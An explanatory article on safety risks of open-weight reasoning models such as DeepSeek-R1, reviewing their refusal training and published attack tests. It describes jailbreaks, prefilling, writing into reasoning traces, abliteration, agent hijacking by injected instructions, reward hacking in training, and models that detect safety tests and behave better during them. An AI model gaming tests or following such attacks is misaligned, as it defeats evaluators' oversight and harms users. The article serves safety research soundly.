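# Safety Risks of Open-Weight Reasoning Models

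## Open-weight reasoning models and how they are made to refuse

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that anyone can download, run and alter, and that writes out extended reasoning before answering. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A later example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. These models do well on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, as other companies do with models they keep on their own servers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model also receives the parameters that produce these refusals, and can modify them.

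The worry about open-weight reasoning models is that users can easily get them to produce harmful output, that their detailed written reasoning does not make them well understood, and that people can strip out the training to refuse and misuse what remains. All three concerns depend on how a developer builds refusal into a model, and R1 is a good case to study because DeepSeek described its training at length. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the short account in Nature. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called it the first peer-reviewed study of the model. A longer version by the same team, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the full supplement and most of the detail about safety.

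### Weights, and what it means to open them

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute its output from its input. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts these numbers, so everything a model has learned, including refusal, is in the weights.

Companies and journalists often call a model "open source" when its weights are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, prefer "open-weight" for most such releases, because the developers publish neither the training code nor the training data. Open-source software also normally comes with a licence that places few restrictions on its users. Meta's Llama models lack both the published training materials and such a licence. DeepSeek calls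 R1 open source and releases it under the permissive MIT licence, but Bengio and colleagues list it as open-weight. The distinction matters less for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it. The missing data is more of a handicap for outside researchers, who cannot repeat the full training without it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a determined user only has to find someone with a stored copy. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The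 developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor use, notice a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to its source.

These same properties make open weights attractive to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on site, or to a university group that cannot afford to train a large model itself. Much interpretability research also requires access to the weights. These benefits make a serious case for release, and they do not depend on whether the models reliably refuse harmful requests.

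### How DeepSeek taught R1 to reason

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books to continue text. The team first trained this model into an experimental one, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.

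R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward checked whether the model's final answer to a math problem matched the known answer, or whether its code passed the tests. The format reward checked whether the model had put its reasoning between two designated markers before the answer. The text between the markers is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and neither reward evaluated its content.

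For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt with the others in its group. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, then attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps easy and hard questions on the same scale. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives without being shown how.

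This procedure trained R1-Zero only to answer questions in mathematics, coding and logic correctly, so the model had no safety fine-tuning (training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests). DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights along with the rest.

R1-Zero's traces were also unpleasant to read because they mixed English and Chinese, and the model handled ordinary requests poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and started with "cold-start data", a few thousand examples of reasoning in a form that people like. The team collected attempts by R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them in the same style, and annotators checked the results. This is why R1 tends to reason as "I", where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. In the supplement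 to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek warns that this style may win unwarranted trust from users, and that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". This is probably a reason to be cautious about reading R1's trace as a transcript of its thinking.

A first stage of reinforcement learning followed, with the rewards for accuracy and format and one addition, a language-consistency reward:

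language reward = (words of the trace in the target language) / (all words of the trace)

For an English question, a trace wholly in English scores 1 and a trace half in Chinese scores 0.5. DeepSeek added this score directly to the final reward. When it tested the measure on a smaller model, the language of the traces stayed stable and the coding score fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read. R1's traces are therefore legible partly because DeepSeek rewarded legibility in training, so their legibility is little evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

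The next stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 fixed examples, which the model learned to imitate. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model had solved after the first stage of reinforcement learning. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Its breakdown has no category for refusals, though the reused data may well contain some.

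DeepSeek estimates that the whole training sequence, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000 in rented computing, not counting the base model. At that price, other groups with a strong open base model could afford to train it to reason, with or without the safety training.

### Where safety enters

The documented safety training comes in the second and last stage of reinforcement learning. Here the reward is a sum:

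reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is again the rule-based check of answers and format. General requests have no such check, so DeepSeek used reward models, which are separate networks trained to predict how good or how safe a response is.

DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines. The model was trained to classify each response individually. For the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of responses and had DeepSeek-V3 choose the better one in each pair. Every general question in the training belongs to either the safety set, which has 12,000 questions, or the helpfulness set, and only the corresponding reward model scores the answers.

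The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to disturb the underlying reasoning as little as possible. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the answer. This is sensible for a model that shows its trace to the user, since the trace can contain dangerous information even when the answer is a polite refusal. However, training that penalises unsafe text in the trace changes what the model writes there, and may not change whatever produces the answer to the same degree. Monitoring that relies on the trace may therefore be less reliable.

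The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general data and the preference-based rewards only for the last 400. It kept this phase short to limit reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. The short phase limited that damage, but it also meant that R1 was trained on the safety reward late and briefly. A step count does not measure how deeply a behaviour has settled, and a few hundred steps can change a model a good deal. But R1 had most of its reasoning ability before the safety reward was introduced, which makes it at least plausible that someone could remove the refusals and leave the ability in place.

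The smaller models in the R1 family never went through this stage. DeepSeek made six of them, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by distillation, fine-tuning existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on the 800,000 samples. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to them, so the safety reward did not influence them directly. It also had little indirect influence, because the reasoning samples date from before the second stage. Any refusals in the distilled models must therefore come from the general samples or from the original models. Only the 70-billion-parameter version started from a model that its developer had already trained as an assistant. The distilled models are also the ones in the family most likely to run on an ordinary computer.

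### What a downloaded copy keeps

The methods described so far all change the model's weights. Companies that offer a model as a service usually also add system-level safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and account checks that run outside the model.

DeepSeek's own service uses what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's query against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a review prompt containing eleven safety standards, and the verdict determines whether the service retracts the conversation. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system, and the results differed widely, especially under deliberate attack.

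A downloaded copy has the trained refusals but not the keyword list, the reviewing model or the ability to retract answers. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add similar safeguards. A responsible business can do so, but someone who downloads the model to get harmful answers will not. A safety score measured on a company's website may therefore not apply to the downloadable model, and anyone testing an "open" model has to make clear which of the two they examined.

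### Three routes to a harmful answer

The most familiar way to get around a model's refusals is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. The user looks for an input, called a jailbreak, that gets an answer to a request the model was trained to refuse. It might wrap the request in a fiction, a false premise or an assigned role. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but a filter outside the model may catch the result, and the company can watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account. An attacker with a local copy can try as often as they like without being monitored.

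A second route is to write into the model's context or its reasoning. A language model continues whatever text it receives and cannot reliably distinguish its own text from text written by others. In R1-Zero's training template, the user's question comes first, then the reasoning between its markers, then the answer. A hosted service normally assembles this text and lets the user supply only the question. A person who runs the model locally controls all of it, and can write the start of the reasoning trace as though the model had produced it. The model then continues reasoning from that text. Long traces arguably increase this vulnerability, since much of the answer is settled during the reasoning.

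Open release lets anyone change a model's weights, which is called tampering. One form, malicious fine-tuning, is further training meant to remove refusals or to raise ability in a dangerous field. Another, abliteration, is a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusal and leaves most other abilities intact. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can see the requests and reject them. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards accidentally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. A developer who adapts an open model to legal drafting may therefore make it less safe and never find out.

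The number of people who can take this last route is disputed. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for a model of R1's full size, but it is much less reassuring for the distilled versions. They also note that one person's modified copy can spread to many others who could not have made it.

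### DeepSeek's own statement of the risk

In the ethics and safety statement of DeepSeek's Nature paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks can lead R1 to generate dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. They add that R1's stronger reasoning lets it offer plans with "better operational feasibility and executability", and that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

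The evidence for the three admissions varies in strength. DeepSeek tested jailbreaks itself, and the supplement reports the results. The remark about more workable plans is a judgement, because the company's safety tests measure how often responses are unsafe, not whether a plan would succeed. The statement cites no experiment for the fine-tuning risk. It offers the risk control system as a remedy, which by DeepSeek's assessment raises R1's safety from moderate to "a superior standard". That system protects users of DeepSeek's own service, and of any other service whose operator builds an equivalent, but it cannot stop the owner of a private copy from retraining it.

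## Attack tests on models as released

An attack test measures how often people can get harmful answers out of a model without changing its weights. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers have run many such tests on open-weight reasoning models since DeepSeek released R1, and the attacks' success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but a good deal of it comes from how testers set up the tests, so a rate means little to readers who don't know the method.

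### How an attack test works

The testers begin with a request set, a list of requests that a safe model should refuse. A popular one is HarmBench, a public collection that covers cybercrime, misinformation and other harms. They then apply an attack. This may be a fixed passage of text that they attach to every request, or a second language model that keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The result is the attack success rate:

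attack success rate = (requests that drew a harmful answer) / (requests tried)

Every part of the test set-up can change the attack success rate. The rate rises when the requests are mild, because models answer many of them even without an attack, and falls when the attack is weak. It is also higher if the judge counts every answer without a refusal as harmful instead of checking for usable content. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare, and the most informative results come from a single team that ran the same test on several models.

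Small samples add uncertainty. Suppose an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a test. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is p⁵⁰. The usual 95% interval excludes any p that would make the result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower end is where p⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.93. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 93% to 100%. That range is fairly narrow for such a small test, but it applies only to requests like the ones in the sample, and HarmBench is not a random sample of what criminals want to know.

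Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the attempts may not be independent. An average of 10% could also mean that one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, in which case repeating a request 20 times achieves no more than trying it once. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. A low success rate on a single attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe if people can run it at home, where nobody tracks how many times they try.

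### Cisco's 50 prompts

The best-known attack test of R1 dates from January 2025, shortly after the model's release. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. They used an automatic refusal detector, and people checked its results. The algorithm found jailbreaks that got R1 to comply with all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

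Cisco (2025) later included the comparison with other models in a brochure for its product AI Defense. The intervals in this table are calculated from Cisco's percentages, assuming 50 prompts per model.

| Model | Weights | Reasoning model? | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | yes | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | no | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o | closed | no | 86% | 73–94% |
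| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | no | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | no | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | closed | yes | 26% | 15–40% |

Llama 3.1's 96% attack success rate is 48 of 50 requests, and chance alone could easily produce the two-request difference from R1. Llama 3.1 is an ordinary chat model, so the weakness was not limited to reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview, the other reasoning model in the test, held up best. These results make it hard to accept Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's training methods, including reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test measured how well R1's refusals held up and could not identify why they failed.

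Some of the gap between R1 and o1-preview may also come from safeguards outside the models' weights. Closed models usually run behind their makers' filters, and Cisco itself attributes o1's resistance to "model guardrails".

Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and its write-up recommends buying such protection from a third party, so it is worth checking its results against a source with a different interest. DeepSeek had good reason to want R1 to look safe, yet its own figures for the model under attack are not much better than Cisco's.

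### DeepSeek's own figures

For the safety evaluation in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. GPT-4o judged each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection, where a safe answer engages with the question and points out the risks. DeepSeek compared a sample of these verdicts with human ones and found agreement above 95%. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

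| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, plain question | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

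Without the risk control system, jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from about a quarter to 85.9%. This was far higher than any other model's share in the table, including the 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model from the same base. R1 also rejected fewer questions under attack than when DeepSeek asked them plainly, while the other companies' models rejected many more.

The risk control system reverses which questions are riskier. With it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of the jailbreak questions, compared with 8.5% of the plain ones. This is probably because jailbreaks contain suspicious wording that a keyword list can catch, and the reviewing model's prompt includes a specific warning about manipulation. The system worked almost entirely by blocking, rejecting 87.3% of the answers to jailbreak questions. This has little effect on honest users, since few of them paste in jailbreaks.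 But the system also raised the rejection rate for plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, and some of those questions had safe answers that a user might have wanted.

DeepSeek concludes that open models have more serious jailbreak problems than closed ones because local copies lack a filter to catch unsafe answers. But Qwen2.5 is also an open-weight model, and its 29.7% is about the same as GPT-4o's 30.4%. The missing filter explains why R1's unsafe answers get through on a private computer, but not why R1 produces so many of them.

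DeepSeek's remark that R1 does "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour also depends on the risk control system. With the system, that category has the lowest unsafe rate of the four main groups, at 6.6%. Without it, as when people download the model, the rate is 28.9%, the second highest.

The headline rates combine Chinese and English questions. DeepSeek also translated the test set into 50 languages, making 9,330 questions in total, and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 alone scored 74.2% of the possible points, close to GPT-4o's 75.2% but below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. R1 scored at least 60% in every language, so its refusals seem to carry over reasonably well when no jailbreak is used. The jailbreak test was separate, so these scores do not show whether attacks work better in some languages than in others.

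### What counts as a harmful answer

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, the test set Cisco had used. It first used a fairly small model, Llama-2-13B, as the judge, but switched to GPT-4o after finding the verdicts unreliable. With GPT-4o judging, R1 alone scored 35 out of 100 for safety, compared with 67 for DeepSeek-V3 and 83 for Qwen2.5.

DeepSeek attributed much of R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright requests. For example, R1 failed to refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". An attack success rate gives this failure the same weight as providing instructions for a weapon, though most people who worry about dangerous AI are not thinking of copyright.

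R1's score rose from 35 to 58 when the grading excluded its reasoning trace. In many of its failures, the objectionable text was in the reasoning and the final answer was acceptable. Whether to count these failures depends on who can read the trace. A company can hide it from users, but anyone running a local copy can read it.

DeepSeek appears to have put the HarmBench requests to R1 without an attack, and R1 still failed on about two thirds of them. R1 would probably have given some of the answers counted in Cisco's 100% even without Cisco's algorithm. This doesn't make R1 look any safer, but it makes the 100% a poor measure of how much the attack added. A test that reports failure rates both with and without an attack, as DeepSeek's in-house test does, is more useful.

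### Attacks that take several turns

Most of these tests allow one message and one answer. In a real conversation, an attacker can begin harmlessly, escalate slowly and rephrase after each refusal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025), another Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models, including several that can write reasoning traces, both ways. The average attack success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations. DeepSeek V3.1, a successor to R1 that can answer with or without a trace, went from 18% to 80%. GLM-4.5-Air, from the developer now called Z.AI, went from 7% to 48%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 6% to 40%.

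These numbers are less reliable than their two decimal places in the original suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model by 2025, both conducted the attacks and judged whether they had worked. DeepSeek's experience with HarmBench shows the risk of using a weak judge, and Chang and colleagues say the results may include false positives and negatives. The sample size is also unclear. The paper lists 96 malicious goals and five strategies for each, which would take 480 conversations per model, but gives a total of 499 conversations for all eight models. If the total is right, each model had about 62 conversations, and DeepSeek's 80% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

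The single prompts and the conversations also used different requests, so the rise from 13% to 64% does not isolate the effect of the extra turns. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest rate in conversation, 26%, which Chang and colleagues attribute to Google's emphasis on safety. But the version they tested has only one billion parameters, and a model that small may be too weak to give an attacker what they want.

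Closed models are also vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 of them and found attack success rates from 8% to 88%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2% on single prompts to 11% in conversation, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73%, but all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. The tests did not include the filters a company might add in a finished product. The highest rate, 88%, was close to the 93% for the worst open model in the earlier study, which suggests that open release is not the source of the weakness. However, unlike the maker of an open model, the maker of a closed one can still address the weakness after release.

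Reasoning seems to help in some of these tests. Conley and Chang found that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn attack success rate by 45 percentage points. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful behaviours against the ordinary version and on 42 against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length. Successful attacks took about 17 turns on average against the thinking version, compared with 1.6 against the ordinary one. A 42% success rate is still high when an attacker pays only for electricity, but writing out a reasoning trace clearly doesn't have to make a model as extremely weak as R1.

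Anyone with a local copy can also write the opening of the model's response, which researchers call prefilling. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) claims to be the first comprehensive analysis of this attack on recent open-weight models. The attack worked on every model tested, including the reasoning models, and often succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attacks tailored to a particular model succeeded even more often. Some companies also offer prefilling on their hosted services, but they can switch it off.

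### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The most secure was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. It responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

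The evaluation also covered agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks that hide malicious instructions in an email, website or other data that an AI agent processes. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell how often the attacks succeeded. The user is the victim of a hijacking, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak, so a business that adopts an open model in good faith is exposed to this threat.

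CAISI did this work under a presidential plan that calls for evaluations of Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI may therefore have chosen comparisons that favour US models. However, the 94% figure is in line with the 85.9% that DeepSeek itself reported for the original R1, and CAISI's later findings about another Chinese developer were more favourable.

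TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' services. That cannot be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic has their weights, so the 8% for the American models may include the effect of company filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between available products, but it is probably biased against DeepSeek as a measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. The American models also included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so the evaluation did not purely compare open models with closed ones.

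### Models released since

Results for newer models vary much more. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad safety benchmark, jailbreaks raised the attack success rate for DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.3% to 9.6%. For V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek tuned for especially long reasoning, the rate rose from 11.7% to 45.3%. It rose from 1.3% to 18.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for its successor, Kimi K2.5. An open-weight model can evidently resist a standard set of jailbreaks well if its developer works on the problem.

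A low score against a standard set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist others, as DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested this model for the research organisation FAR.AI with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4 Pro blocked every request when they asked plainly, but three kinds of attack each worked at least 98% of the time in every field: a public jailbreak, a false claim of authority, and prefilling. Someone had shared the jailbreak on social media for use on DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without any changes.

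The sample probably included at least a couple of hundred trials, given an overall rate of 99.6% for two of the attacks. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service for developers rather than a local copy. In DeepSeek's tests, R1's risk control system had cut unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%, so either the company does not apply such a system to developers' requests or the attacks got past it. A hosted model is better protected than a local one only if the host runs effective safeguards.

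Other testers found the same weakness in V4 Pro. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that in Neo Research's tests, a three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it. The article also raises a general problem with attack tests. If a model can detect a safety test and behaves better during one, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in ordinary use.

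CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed government test of a 2026 open-weight model. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The agency ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and gave the model 30 malicious cyber requests, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, but an automated system searching for new attacks found ones that worked sooner than it did for closed American models.

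GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse because they measure only what prompting can achieve, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

Comparing the hosted and local versions of a model directly is worthwhile but easy to get wrong. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and reasoning on, with the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. Since Kimi K2 and Grok behaved so differently with and without reasoning, a gap between these two versions of K3 could come from either the filter or the reasoning setting.

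### Harmful help without a jailbreak

Most attack tests use obviously malicious requests. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which an agent had to develop a working exploit for a software flaw, with no stated bad intent. The model never refused. Security professionals do this kind of work legitimately, so refusing would not always be right. But an attacker who describes the task neutrally may not need a jailbreak.

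Moonshot's Kimi K3 assisted with both exploit development and offensive cyber operations in a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and its safeguards did not intervene, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. R1 had also given unsafe answers to a quarter of DeepSeek's questions when no one was trying to trick it. Jailbreak success rates don't count harmful help that a model gives without being tricked, even though this help takes the least effort to obtain.

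### Whether the answers are any use

Some of the answers counted as "harmful" are clearly vague, wrong or available from a search engine, which is a reason to doubt that these rates matter. Song lyrics, for example, are easy to find, and HarmBench's judges do not check whether instructions would work.

In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured detail by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. The best jailbreak often made the answers less detailed. A simple count of successes would have missed this because it scores a vague answer the same as a precise plan. The biology test likewise measured compliance and detail, but not accuracy.

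The loss of detail does not seem to happen in every case. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, and gave detailed answers to severe threat scenarios. This is more worrying than a high success rate alone, although ability on test questions is only indirect evidence that a harmful plan would succeed.

Testers can measure success at cyberattacks directly by checking whether an exploit works. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploit development, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The 41 tasks all involved flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of them, while the strongest comparison models achieved it on 20 on average.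 The testers had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, so the results compare ability. In mid-2026, an open-weight model that did not refuse could do a good part of this work but not the hardest part, and the models that could do that part were available to the public only behind their developers' filters.

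## Comparisons of reasoning models with the models they were built from

Neither Cisco's test of R1 nor a ranking of finished products can show whether learning to reason made R1 less safe. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone cannot explain the gap. They also have different base models and safety training, and a policy filter in OpenAI's service may have blocked some of the unsafe requests.

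A paired comparison keeps more of the test conditions constant. Testers give the same requests to two versions of a model, one with reasoning training and one without, and use the same judge for both.

The cleanest comparison is between an assistant that already refuses harmful requests and a copy fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The two differ only in the fine-tuning, so a change in refusals almost certainly comes from it. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 is less clean. DeepSeek built both on V3-Base but gave each its own further training, including safety training, so a difference could come from either model's further training. Switching off the reasoning trace in a model such as DeepSeek V3.1 leaves the weights unchanged, so it shows the effect of writing out the reasoning, not of the training.

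### R1, a distilled model and their counterparts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested two pairs: V3 with R1, and Llama 3.3 70B with the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it. They added o3-mini for reference. The plain requests came from four sets:

- AirBench, 5,694 prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies
- 377 requests for help with cyberattacks
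- 500 tasks that misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs
- 200 simulated conversations in which the model has to trick another model into a harmful step (spear phishing)

GPT-4o judged the responses. For the first three sets, a response counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the request. A phishing conversation counted as safe only if the model never attacked. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models with 810 jailbreak prompts and 251 prompt injections, which insert instructions meant to override the model's original ones. The table gives the share of unsafe responses or successful attacks.

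| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled R1 70B | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| Cyberattack help | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% |
| Code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| Phishing | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

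The distilled model did worse than Llama on all four sets of plain requests, with the largest gap on the code interpreter tasks. But it resisted jailbreaks better, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation reduced safety "consistently in all the safety tests". R1 also resisted jailbreaks better than V3 and gave fewer unsafe answers on AirBench, the broadest set, but it was weaker in cybersecurity.

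One reason, based on the prompt injection results, may be that the reasoning training made the distilled model more willing to do what a user directly tells it to do. Injected instructions in the user's own message worked on the distilled model 33.7% of the time and on Llama 15.8% of the time. When the instructions were hidden in other material, they worked 58.2% of the time on both models.

o3-mini was the safest model on every row, but it also refused 7.2% of 250 harmless questions outright, compared with 3.2% for R1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see all the safety mechanisms around it.

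### Harmful text in the trace

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the reasoning traces by the same criteria as the answers. The traces were less safe than the answers in every comparison. For R1, the difference was small on AirBench, where 48.5% of traces and 51.6% of answers were rated safe. It was much larger under jailbreaks, where 18.9% of traces and 33.2% of answers were rated safe.

In the more serious cases, R1 described harmful techniques in the trace and then refused in the answer. In others, it identified the problem early and turned to a safer version of the task, but mentioned some related general information. The grading may explain part of the difference, because a long trace has more chances than a short answer to include something that helps an attacker.

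The share of reasoning traces with risky content also varies widely between models. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, found such content in 6.7% of R1's traces in response to harmful requests, 49.6% of those by Mistral's Magistral Medium, and none of DeepSeek V3.1's.

### V3 against R1 in other tests

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 200 HarmBench requests to V3 and R1 without any attack. They left out the copyright requests that had hurt R1's score in DeepSeek's own test. They used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, to judge the responses. The number of requests in each category can be worked out from the percentages.

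| Category | Requests | V3 harmful | R1 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Harassment | 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 3.4% | 12.1% |
| Misinformation | 34 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| General harm | 21 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| All | 200 | 18.0% | 30.0% |

R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. Half of that difference came from the 28 requests about weapons and drugs, to which R1 gave 13 harmful answers and V3 gave one. The difference on these requests is too large to be chance, but it is based on a few requests from one collection. When FlagEval's testers gave later versions of both models 20 new requests of this kind, R1 scored 40% for harmfulness and V3 scored 45%.

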